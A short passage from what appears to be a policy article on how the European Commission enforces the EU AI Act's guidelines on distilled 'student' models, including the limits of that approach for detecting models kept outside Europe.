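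The guidelines aren't binding. They record how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively, and the Commission can revise its list of exemptions as techniques change. That flexibility suits a regulator that has its own staff and can demand documents and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. This approach also depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. A developer that keeps a student model for its own research, or offers it only outside Europe, doesn't have to tell the Commission about the teacher, so a treaty's inspectors would have to find that student some other way.
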